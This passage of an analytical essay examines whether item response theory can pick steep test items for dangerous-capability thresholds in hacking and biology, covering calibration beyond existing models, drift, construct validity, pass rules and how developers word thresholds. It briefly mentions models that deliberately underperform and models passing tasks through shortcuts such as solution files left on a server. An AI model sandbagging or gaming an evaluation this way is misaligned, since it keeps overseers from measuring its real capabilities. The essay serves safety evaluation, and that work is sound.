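This result is a reason for caution about the proposal, but it doesn't test the proposal directly. None of the methods in the table chose items by discrimination or by Fisher information at a cut point, and all of them predicted a full score rather than deciding whether a model was above or below such a point. Part of the failure came from regressions that a threshold test wouldn't use. The gp-IRT method, the only one in the table that uses fitted item parameters, lost far less accuracy than the other methods that chose items.

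Researchers could test directly whether the items still work for stronger models by using existing leaderboard results, with no new model runs. They would set a cut point high in the leaderboard's range, calibrate the items only on models below it, choose steep items near it, and count how many of the stronger models the test correctly places above it. They could then compare that count with the results for items chosen by difficulty alone and items chosen at random. Until someone does this, a tester could add a few dozen random items to a threshold test. If a model's score on the steep items predicts that it will pass 40% of the random items but it passes 70%, the calibration has probably failed for that model.

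### Items that no model has passed

The direct test would still use items that some calibration models pass. If the cut point is well above every existing model, all of them will fail most of the items suited to it. When every model fails an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's difficulty increases, whatever its discrimination, so the maximum likelihood estimate of difficulty is infinite. The data also can't be used to estimate the item's discrimination, so any finite estimates of the two parameters come from the prior.

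Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method in effect gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model would quickly move to these items but could not rank them by difficulty. They recommend regularly updating the calibration with results from new models.

A few passes don't help much either. Suppose the strongest existing model has an ability of 2 and the cut point is at 3.5. The table shows the chance of passing each of two items.

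| Ability | Item with a = 1, b = 4 | Item with a = 2, b = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 50% | 88% |

The strongest model is equally likely to pass either item, and weaker models nearly always fail both. With 30 calibration models whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail the first item and a 65% chance that all of them fail the second. Of 100 models of average ability, only about two would pass the first item, and probably none would pass the second.

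The two items differ greatly at the cut point, though. Suppose a tester uses ten items of one kind and flags any model that passes at least six. The test flags a model at 3.5 about 90% of the time if the items have a = 2 and b = 3, but only 13% of the time if they have a = 1 and b = 4. The tester could hardly tell from existing models' results which case applies.

Items at the top of the calibrated range can also mislead testers. If only the strongest model passes an item, the item splits the models perfectly and looks extremely steep. A tester who looks for steep items near the top will therefore tend to find items whose apparent steepness depends on one or two passes.

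Some items that no model passes are broken. On SWE-bench Verified, 27 of the 500 problems went unsolved in every run. Some of these may be extremely hard, and others may have faulty checks that reject correct solutions, but the results look the same either way. An item belongs in a threshold test only after someone has solved it or at least verified a reference solution.

The shortage of strong test takers mainly affects developers at the frontier, because the first model to approach a threshold has no stronger models before it that could help to calibrate harder items. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, GPT-5.5 was already much stronger and could have helped.

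### Other test takers

Human experts can pass items that no model can. Their results can confirm that an item is solvable and give a rough idea of its difficulty. But an item's discrimination among people may differ from its discrimination among AI models.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether questions that discriminate well among people also do so among models. It used 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams, whose discrimination was already known from students' answers. Discrimination here means the correlation between passing a question and the total score, rather than the a of the 2PL. Chen, Li and colleagues gave the questions to 42 language models under four prompts and calculated a similar correlation from the models' answers. Among questions for the same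 level of English, discrimination among models correlated only .23 with discrimination among students. Questions that separated strong students from weak ones were only slightly more likely to separate strong models from weak ones. Estimates from 42 models are noisy, which lowers the correlation, and reading questions are very different from virology questions. Even so, the result is a reason not to use discriminations estimated from human experts to choose questions for models.

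Experts are also scarce. If a simulated network attack takes an expert 20 hours, calibrating that one item on 100 experts would take 2,000 hours of expert time.

Testers could also give existing models more attempts to approximate stronger ones. This raises their pass rates but doesn't show how steeply an item's pass rate rises with ability. A model at an ability of 2 has a 12% chance of passing each item in the earlier table on a single attempt. Ten independent attempts give it a 72% chance of passing each item at least once. A stronger model, at 3.5, would pass one item 38% of the time and the other 73%.

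A bigger token budget for a single attempt might be a better substitute, because the model can then reason for longer or recover from mistakes. A better scaffold can also help. Bulut estimated the effect of scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal. The standard deviation was about 1.5 log-odds between models and 0.5 between scaffolds. Replacing an average scaffold with one that is a standard deviation better would raise a model's ability by about a third of the standard deviation between models. That could extend the calibrated range a little beyond the strongest model in an ordinary scaffold, but probably not far enough to reach a distant cut point.

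Changing one model's prompt is no substitute for testing different models. Chen and colleagues told each model to answer as a student of low, medium or high proficiency, but accuracy under the high and low prompts differed by only 0.56 percentage points on average. When they calculated discrimination from the four versions of a single model, it had essentially no correlation with the values calculated from human answers. Using 42 different models with no assigned role gave a correlation of .21.

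Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can change ability much more. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on hacking tasks and use it as a stand-in for a future model. But the fine-tuned model might pass items that resemble its training tasks and improve little on others. The estimated discriminations would then partly reflect how closely each item resembles those tasks. Several fine-tuned versions of one model would also provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent test takers. The developer would also be deliberately making a model more dangerous.

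Developers could use past generations to check whether boosted models are good stand-ins for later ones. They would take models from a year or two ago, boost them with fine-tuning or larger budgets, and calibrate a set of hard items on them. They would then compare the discrimination estimates with those from the ordinary models that came later. If the two sets agreed, developers would have some reason to trust the method for the next generation.

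### Predicting an item's properties from its content

A tester might avoid needing strong models by predicting an item's difficulty from its text. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, with 22 datasets and 172 language models. They used a small language model to convert each question into 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from these numbers. Ability estimates and predicted answers based on this formula were about as good as those from ordinary calibration, including on questions not used to fit the formula.

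The formula predicts an item's difficulty but not its discrimination. Truong and colleagues used the Rasch model because the 2PL did no better on their data, probably for lack of enough models to estimate its extra parameters. They also removed items on which every model got the same result, so the formula was not fitted to any items that all models failed. Their main results don't include a test on models stronger than those used for calibration. For an item too hard for every existing model, the formula would have to extrapolate beyond its training data in both text and difficulty.

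Still, a reliable prediction of difficulty would be very useful, because the tester could also use it to calculate discrimination. In the two-item example, models at an ability of 2 pass 12% of the time, which means that a(2 − b) is about −2. If b is 4, then a must be 1, and if b is 3, a must be 2. But a small error in the predicted difficulty can change the result a lot. If the true difficulty is 3, a prediction of 2.5 would give a = 4 and a prediction of 3.5 would give a = 1.3, when the true value is 2. The tester would need accurate difficulties and enough attempts by strong models to measure a low pass rate well.

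Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions at a requested difficulty. On average, the questions' estimated difficulty was within about 0.15 units of the request. But the estimates came from the same formula that guided the training, not from models' success on the questions, so they are weak evidence that the generator could write items for a cut point beyond the tested range.

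A different approach is to rate what each item demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, from 0 to "5+". GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate the 16,108 items in the ADeLe battery, which come from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of .86 with the consensus of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

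An item's position on such a scale doesn't depend on whether any model passes it, so this approach handles hard items more naturally than ordinary calibration does. A new model's ability estimate also depends only on its own results. The main obstacle is that every item at level 5 or above gets the same rating, so if the threshold falls in that region, testers again couldn't rank the hardest items unless someone extended the rubrics. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that predictions could be less accurate when items' demands are far above or below a model's ability. The method fits one curve per model on each scale, so it doesn't estimate how steep each item's own curve is.

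Predicting discrimination directly from text has worked badly so far. Chen and colleagues gave their 42 models reading questions with the answers and asked them to estimate each question's discrimination among students. Across 168 combinations of model and prompt, the median correlation between estimated and true values was .01 for questions of the same level. The highest was .17, which is probably inflated because it was the best of 168 results. Giving models examples with known discriminations taught them the usual range of values but didn't improve their ranking of questions at the same level. Formulas and a small language model trained on the known values also had correlations near zero.

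Even a correlation of .17 would be of little use. If a tester chose the 10% of questions with the highest predicted discrimination, their true discrimination would be only about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Discrimination might be easier to predict among AI models than among students, but a tester couldn't assume so.

The models' own answers are more useful for screening out poor questions. When Chen and colleagues flagged the fifth of questions that discriminated least among models, they caught 41% of the questions that discriminated very poorly among students. About a quarter of the flagged questions were in that group, twice the rate in the whole set. Such screening could reduce human reviewers' work, but it can't identify which items are steep at a particular cut point.

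Of these substitutes, rated demands and predicted difficulties seem the most promising for estimating the difficulty of items above the tested range. None of the substitutes yet gives a trustworthy estimate of how well those items discriminate.

### Drift between model generations

An item's parameters may also change over time, even at ability levels that earlier models already reached. Psychometricians call this parameter drift. It can happen when public items leak into training data. Newer models may then pass an item from memory, which makes it easier. If weak models remember the item as well as strong ones do, it also discriminates less between them.

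New training methods can cause drift even without a leak. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that models' knowledge depended mainly on their size, whereas models trained to reason at length had a particular advantage on logical and quantitative tasks. So a reasoning item and a knowledge item that were equally hard for earlier models would not be equally hard for these. A hacking test that mixes the two kinds of item could drift in the same way.

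Relationships between scores on whole benchmarks have stayed fairly stable as new models have been released. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores of 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 percentage points, close to the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random from the full table. But a benchmark score averages many items, so some items could become easier relative to others without changing the score much. The same shifts could have a much larger effect on the score of a threshold test with only five or ten items.

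Testers can look for drift by giving the same items to both generations of models.

1. Calibrate the shared items separately on each generation.
2. Put the two sets of estimates on one scale. The average model in each generation has an ability of 0 on its own scale, so if the new generation is stronger, all the difficulties will appear lower. If the spread of ability also differs, the scale needs stretching too.
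3. Compare each item's difficulty and discrimination across the generations, allowing for their standard errors.
4. Set aside the items that have clearly changed, and repeat the comparison with the rest.

Suppose four shared items had difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the old generation of models and −1, 0, 1 and 0.5 for the new one. The first three each fell by one unit, as a general rise in ability would produce. The last fell by 2.5 units, 1.5 more than the others. It may have leaked, or it may need a skill that improved faster than the rest.

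Changes in difficulty are much easier to detect than changes in discrimination. Suppose each generation has 100 independent models of known ability, and an item with discrimination a = 3 has a difficulty 1.5 standard deviations above each generation's average ability. The difference between the two generations' difficulty estimates would have a standard error of about 0.26, so a shift of one unit would be easy to detect. But if the item's discrimination halved to 1.5, the change would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and the tester could easily miss it. Both changes would be harder to detect with the few dozen models that usually make up a generation.

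The comparison also fails if all the shared items drift together. If every item has leaked and become 0.4 units easier, step 2 overestimates the new models' ability by 0.4 units, which would cause false alarms in a threshold test. A tester can detect this by giving both generations new items that neither has seen. If the new generation is 1.0 unit ahead on the old items but 0.6 ahead on the new ones, the other 0.4 is probably drift. Developers would therefore need to keep older models available for testing after withdrawing them from public use.

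## Does a steep item measure the dangerous skill?

An item's discrimination is measured against θ, which is whatever ability best explains the calibration models' results on the pool of items. θ may not be hacking ability, even if testers call it that. If models' results differ mainly because some are larger, refuse less or handle the answer format better, θ will mostly reflect size, refusal or format, and the steepest items will be those that depend most on these things.

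### When the fitted ability isn't the dangerous skill

Suppose a pool of hacking items consists mostly of questions that any generally capable model can answer, plus a few that require writing a working exploit. The fitted θ will be close to general capability. Write s for exploit-writing skill, scaled like θ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ for the correlation between s and θ among the calibration models. An exploit item has a slope of α against s. Its slope against θ is lower, because models with the same θ differ in s, so some pass where others fail. If both abilities are normally distributed, the slope against θ is approximately

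a ≈ αρ / √(1 + α²(1 − ρ²)/2.9)

The same formula also gives the slope of a general item against exploit skill. The table compares an exploit item whose α is 3 with a general item whose slope against θ is 2.

| Correlation between exploit skill and θ | Exploit item's slope against θ | General item's slope against exploit skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
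| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A tester who ranks items by estimated discrimination would choose the general item whenever the correlation is below about 0.88. At a correlation of 0.5, the tester would reject an item whose slope against the dangerous skill is 3 and keep one whose slope is 0.7.

This matters most for specialised models. Suppose the cut point is 1.5 on both scales, and a developer trains a model of average general capability until its exploit skill reaches 2.5. The model would pass a general item of difficulty 1.5 only 5% of the time, so a test made of such items would place it below the cut point. It would pass an exploit item of the same difficulty 95% of the time. A test made of general items could also raise a false alarm about a generally strong model whose developer had removed hacking material from its training data.

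The correlation may often be high, since two numbers per model largely determined the benchmark scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected. At a correlation of 0.9, the exploit item would still be selected. But a high correlation across ordinary models is weak evidence about a model that someone has deliberately specialised.

Model size is a likely source of such correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, examined methods that extract a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. Construct validity means that a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Standard factor models, which psychologists developed for people, ignore model size, and the capabilities they extract from AI results often turn out to be proxies for size. Kearns proposed a model in which size influences capabilities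 and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. On public leaderboard data, this model removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

If a tester calibrates items on models from one billion to one trillion parameters, many items will be steep only because large models pass them and small ones fail. That steepness does little to help the tester decide which of two equally large models can write exploits.

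### The steepest subjects in MMLU

In November 2026, Takayama and Shimizu published discriminations for all 14,042 questions in MMLU, using results from about 6,500 models. They fitted the 2PL separately to each of the exam's 57 subjects. The table shows the three subjects with the highest mean discrimination, the three with the lowest, and three that are closer to dangerous capabilities. Their formula includes an extra factor of 1.702, so the table shows their discriminations multiplied by 1.702.

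| Subject | Questions | Mean discrimination | Questions with zero discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school government and politics | 193 | 3.3 | 3% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 3.2 | 12% |
| High school psychology | 545 | 3.2 | 11% |
| Computer security | 100 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Virology | 166 | 1.3 | 40% |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.9 | 38% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.4 | 58% |
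| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.3 | 46% |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.3 | 45% |

Even removing only the questions with zero discrimination would discard 48% of the questions in the three mathematics subjects and two fifths of those in virology, but only 11% in the top three subjects. Keeping only the steepest questions would probably produce a test dominated by general knowledge. The exact mix is hard to predict because each subject has its own ability scale, and a single fit to the whole exam would give different discriminations.

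The mathematics questions aren't necessarily bad. They were very hard for these models, with median difficulties between 1.2 and 2.3. A model that can't solve a four-option question still picks the right answer about a quarter of the time, whatever its ability. The 2PL has no guessing floor, so it fits a nearly flat curve to such results. The models also couldn't write out their working. One leaderboard recorded the probability the model gave each answer option straight after the question, and the other allowed a single token of output.

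In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues got a very different result for mathematics. Of the 11 benchmarks they analysed, the two with the highest mean discrimination were MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Both required models to produce an answer rather than choose one, and 8 of the 12 models tested were fairly strong at the time. The problems differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that mathematics questions aren't inherently flat.

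Like MMLU's mathematics questions, questions about dangerous skills are likely to be so hard that most calibration models can only guess at the answers. A tester who discards them for low discrimination may lose the questions that would become steep once models are strong enough to answer them.

Zhou and colleagues also tried selecting items by discrimination alone. They ranked models by their scores on the 1,000 most discriminating of the 41,871 items in their pool. These items separated weak models from strong ones well, but the strong models' scores were nearly identical. The resulting ranking correlated at only .38 with a ranking based on human preferences, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. With 1,000 items chosen by Fisher information, the correlation was .90. Human preference is a poor guide to dangerous skill, but the strong models' near-identical scores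 show that the steepest items in a mixed pool can separate only old, small models from newer, larger ones.

### More than one ability

A single θ is a fair summary only if models that do well on some items mostly do well on the others too. This wasn't the case across eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

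They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .01. Some of their criteria favoured two factors rather than three, so they treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

HarmBench gives credit for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models' abilities on the two benchmarks had a strong negative correlation, because strict models did well on the first and badly on the second. When the researchers fitted a single ability to all the items, HarmBench items had mostly positive slopes and OR-Bench-Hard items mostly negative ones. The OR-Bench-Hard items looked faulty only because the fitted ability was close to strictness.

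A similar mixture can affect tests of dangerous skills. To pass an item that requires working attack code, a model must be able to write the code and must not refuse. If half of the calibration models refuse, the item may separate refusing models from compliant ones much more sharply than skilled models from unskilled ones. Testers can reduce this problem by calibrating on versions of the models without refusal training, where developers provide them. Models that deliberately underperform are a separate problem.

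Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that selecting items more efficiently can't fix a score that mixes incompatible abilities.

Even on one benchmark, models with the same total can pass different items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) places models and items on a map. The log-odds that a model passes an item are

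model's overall performance + item's easiness − distance between them on the map

A model is therefore more likely to pass items near it than its overall performance would suggest. Two 70-billion-parameter models differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

Many of the clusters on the map reflected the items' correct answers more than the skills they tested. In a navigation task, the 145 items with the correct answer "No" formed one group and the 105 with the correct answer "Yes" formed another. On four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues also found that items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the evaluator scored option labels, such as A or B, rather than the text of the options.

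These tendencies can greatly change comparisons between models. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers, then removed it. Two models whose totals differed by 14 items moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

Suppose each item in a hacking test is a piece of code that a model must label "vulnerable" or "safe". A model that tends to answer "vulnerable" will pass most of the items where that is the correct answer. If the stronger calibration models share this tendency, those items will look steep, and a selector may fill a ten-item test with them. A new model could then pass by labeling all code vulnerable. Using equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples would help, but requiring a working exploit would be better.

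Leaked answers can also make an item steep. If newer models are both stronger and more likely to have seen the item in training, the pass rate will rise with θ even if the item requires no skill. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found a possible case among items whose answer keys seemed wrong. One model trained to judge responses agreed with the seemingly wrong key on 78% of these items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel couldn't tell whether this model had seen the benchmark data or had been tuned too closely to this kind of benchmark.

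### When stronger models do worse

On some items, the chance of passing falls as ability rises. A wrong answer key is a common reason. Suppose the key for a four-option question marks B as correct, but the right answer is C. Weak models guess and match the key about 25% of the time, while strong models nearly always choose C and so almost never match it. If the question is ambiguous instead, strong models may split between two defensible answers, which gives a flat curve.

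In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used correlations between items, and between each item and the total score, to find faulty questions. If a single ability drives all the results and every item becomes easier as that ability rises, models that pass one item should be at least as likely to pass any other item as models that fail it, so passing an item should correlate positively with the total score. They flagged questions that broke these expectations on nine benchmarks and gave them to experts, who found real flaws in up to 84% of them.

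Faulty questions can especially lower the scores of the strongest models. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest after. If a threshold test had faulty questions, a strong model would lose credit in the same way, and evaluators could miss that it had crossed the threshold.

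Land and Bikel built a more sensitive detector from the four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d to the curve. The chance of passing becomes c + (d − c) × (the 2PL curve), where c is the guessing floor and d is the chance that an extremely strong model passes. They fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second fit was better, stronger models probably gave the keyed answer less often than weaker ones.

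The study used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. The detector flagged 874 items, and 81% of these had wrong or debatable answers, against 3% of unflagged items. Leaving debatable items aside, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong answers. Picking the items with the lowest 2PL discrimination instead gave 72.5%. GPT-5.4 judged which answers were wrong using other strong models' opinions, so its judgements weren't independent of the disagreement that led to the flags.

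Testers can easily miss items with falling curves if their software doesn't allow negative discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu required discrimination to be zero or higher, so their 3,697 questions with zero discrimination may include some that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. A log-normal prior also rules out negative values. Testers can look for these items by checking each item's plain correlation with the total score before fitting the 2PL.

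A low or falling curve can also come from a valid item that tests a rare skill. For example, the correct answer to a virology question might depend on practical laboratory experience that textbooks leave out. Weak models would guess, while strong models would confidently choose the textbook answer, which is wrong. The results would look like those of a question with a wrong answer key, but a model with the laboratory knowledge would answer correctly. Land and Bikel acknowledge that response data can't separate these two cases, and they treat flagged items as candidates for review rather than confirmed errors.

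Specialised models can create the same pattern. Suppose only 5 of 100 calibration models can write one kind of exploit, and all five are small, with a general ability of −0.5. If they pass an item and every other model fails it, the correlation between passing and general ability is about −0.11. An automatic filter would remove the item, even though it is one of the few that detect the skill.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows that an item's apparent quality can depend on the models tested. It had the lowest mean discrimination of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed. Its mean ceiling was also low, at 0.64, which they attribute to flawed or vague questions. Land and Bikel used many more models, including frontier models from 2026. For 151 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they used, answering correctly correlated above .2 with accuracy on the rest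 of the set, and their detector flagged only six. The two studies used different methods, but the most likely explanation is that most of the questions were sound but too hard for the 12 models in the earlier study.

### How scoring changes steepness

Testers can also change an item's steepness without changing the skill it requires, by changing what counts as a pass. For example, suppose a task has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a model of ability θ completes it with probability P. If a pass depends on several results combined, the curve is no longer exactly 2PL, but we can still compare pass rules by the ability at which the chance of passing reaches 50% and by four times the slope at that point. For a 2PL item, these equal the difficulty b and the discrimination a.

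Suppose a simulated attack has ten steps like this one, and the model passes only if it completes all of them. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing is P¹⁰. This reaches 50% when P = 0.933, which requires an ability of ln(0.933/0.067), or 2.6. The slope there is

10 · P⁹ · P(1 − P) = 10 · 0.5 · 0.067 = 0.335

Multiplying the slope by four gives an effective discrimination of 1.34, so the ten-step task is much harder than a single step but only slightly steeper. As the number of steps grows, the effective discrimination approaches 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, but never exceeds it, so length alone won't make a task a sharp test, though a long task may be realistic.

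If a model instead gets ten independent tries and needs only one success, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰. This is the mirror image of the previous rule, so the difficulty falls by 2.6 and the effective discrimination is again 1.34.

Requiring success in at least five of nine tries leaves the difficulty at 0. At that point, each extra percentage point in P adds about 2.5 points to the chance of a majority, so the effective discrimination is 2.5.

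| Rule for passing | Effective difficulty | Effective discrimination | Chance of passing at θ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| All ten steps | 2.6 | 1.34 | 0.1% |
| At least one of ten tries | −2.6 | 1.34 | 99.9% |
| At least five of nine tries | 0 | 2.5 | 50% |

The majority rule makes the item two and a half times as steep without adding a new item, but only by averaging out luck. It also wastes information, since nine separate results would have a total Fisher information of 2.25 at θ = 0, compared with 1.5 for the majority result. A tester who has run nine tries should count the passes rather than reduce the results to a single pass or failure.

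This assumes the tries are independent. If a task depends on one trick, so that a given model either always passes or always fails, nine tries give the same result as one and the majority rule adds no steepness. Real tasks will usually fall between this case and full independence.

Testers should choose the rule to fit the threat. If an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, the model should pass an item if it succeeds at least once in the number of tries the attacker could make. If the concern is a model that carries out a whole attack unaided, the model should have to complete every step to pass. Choosing the rule that gives the steepest curve could produce a test that precisely measures the wrong skill. Testers also need to calibrate each item under the rule they will use, because changing the rule can move an item's difficulty far from the cut point.

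### Choosing content before steepness

Defenders of the proposal can reply that experts would first decide which skills the threshold involves and write or approve items for each. Discrimination would then be used only to rank those items. In psychometrics, a test has content validity if its items properly cover the skills it is meant to measure, and that is mainly for experts to judge.

This is a good answer to the MMLU result, because a selector can't fill a virology test with politics questions if the pool contains only virology. But ranking can still distort the mix of content selected from the pool. If 27 of 30 expert-approved items test textbook knowledge and three test laboratory troubleshooting, θ will mostly reflect textbook knowledge, and the three troubleshooting items may look flat. The final test could then easily leave out troubleshooting, even though all 30 items are relevant.

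Testers can prevent this by fixing the number of items per skill before looking at any item's discrimination. For a biological threshold, experts might require three items each on planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and troubleshooting. The tester would then choose the items in each group that are most informative at the cut point. But balancing topics makes tests longer, as the simulations by Bartroff and colleagues showed.

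If an attack requires every skill, the tester should also avoid scoring the skills as a single ability. The 2PL lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so a model that is excellent at planning but very poor at laboratory work could get the same θ as one that is fairly good at both. Only the second may be able to guide someone through the whole process. A separate cut point for each skill would distinguish the two models, though each skill would need its own items.

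Experts should also review the items rejected on statistical grounds. Two specialists could solve each one without seeing the key. If their answers match the key and the strong models' answers don't, the item may be one of the most valuable in the pool. If their answers match the models' instead, the key is probably wrong.

### Checking what the items measure

Having experts select the items makes it more plausible that the test measures the dangerous skill, but testers still need evidence from outside the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask for two kinds before anyone bases consequential safety claims on a benchmark score. Convergent evidence shows the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and predictive evidence shows it predicts results that matter.

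An uplift trial could provide both. Some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it, and the difference in their success is the uplift. If the steep items measure the right skill, models above the cut point should give clearly more uplift than models below it. Trials are expensive, so there will be few models to compare. With three models above the cut and three below, the three above would rank highest on uplift one time in 20 even if uplift were unrelated to the test. With two on each side, the same match would occur by chance one time in six. Developers would probably have to pool their trials to get convincing evidence.

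A cheaper option is to have experts read each model's complete attempt at an item, without knowing which model made it or whether it passed, and judge whether it showed the skill. If many passes come from shortcuts, such as finding the solution in a file the tester left on the server, the item's steepness reflects how well models find shortcuts.

A third check compares models that have similar general capability but differ in the skill. A developer could train one copy of a model further on hacking and another copy, by the same amount, on something unrelated. Items that measure hacking should separate the two copies, while items that measure general capability or format won't. The hacking tasks used in training must differ from the test items, or the comparison may only show that the first copy memorised them.

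Testers can also change features of an item that shouldn't matter. They could reorder the options, reword the instructions or ask for a written answer instead of a letter, then estimate discrimination again. If an item is steep only in its original format, the format probably causes the steepness. Sampling error complicates this comparison if there are only a few dozen models.

The results of these checks could also improve item selection. A tester could measure an item's slope against an outside score, such as experts' ratings of how far each model gets in a realistic attack, instead of against the pool's own θ. In the earlier example, the exploit item would then recover much of its slope of 3, and the general item's slope would fall toward 0.7. The tester would need outside scores for enough models to estimate a slope, and these are currently much harder to get than benchmark results.

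## Where does the danger threshold lie on the ability scale?

The calculations so far assume a cut point, θc, but calibration can't determine it. Suppose a tester has fitted the 2PL to a table of results, and one biosecurity expert thinks danger begins at an ability of 1 while another thinks it begins at 2. The likelihood of the table depends only on the models' abilities and the items' difficulties and discriminations, so it is the same whichever expert is right. More models or items wouldn't settle the disagreement. A gap in the distribution of abilities wouldn't either, because it mostly reflects which models companies chose to release. Setting the cut point requires evidence about what models of a given ability enable people to do, and a decision about how much of that is acceptable.

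### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's current thresholds appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers help with known weapons. The second, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses CB-2 if it "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. According to the footnotes, the imagined team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, the scarce specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

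In practice, Anthropic weighs several kinds of evidence and makes a judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes experts comparing the model with human specialists of varying skill, trials in which people worked with its help, and automated tests of biological knowledge and design. At that time, the CB-2 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" threat actors make such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such people more productive. It placed the model below the threshold because it meant a much larger change, like continuous access to a world-leading expert. The same test results could therefore put the model above or below the threshold, depending on how the definition was read. Anthropic reworded the threshold in May.

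The threshold for AI research is even harder to place on an ability scale. Anthropic considers it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the earlier rate. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count a case in which overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. No single θc can represent this second criterion, because the same model could meet it at a company with plenty of computing power but not at one that was running short.

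Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

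Outside evaluators weren't sure of the date either. The evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic's August assessment that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If frontier ability rises by one unit a year, the four months between July and November correspond to about a third of a unit. METR had seen a great deal of confidential evidence, but still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

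Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for hacking. The company decided against a general release of Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking skills, but its policy didn't require that decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, does cover hacking. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and in AI research it means help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, bases its thresholds on whether a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks would add to expected harm at a severe scale, and on whether AI has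 substantially accelerated AI development. All three companies describe effects on people, organisations or the world, while test items record whether a model passed a task.

### How human exams set a pass mark

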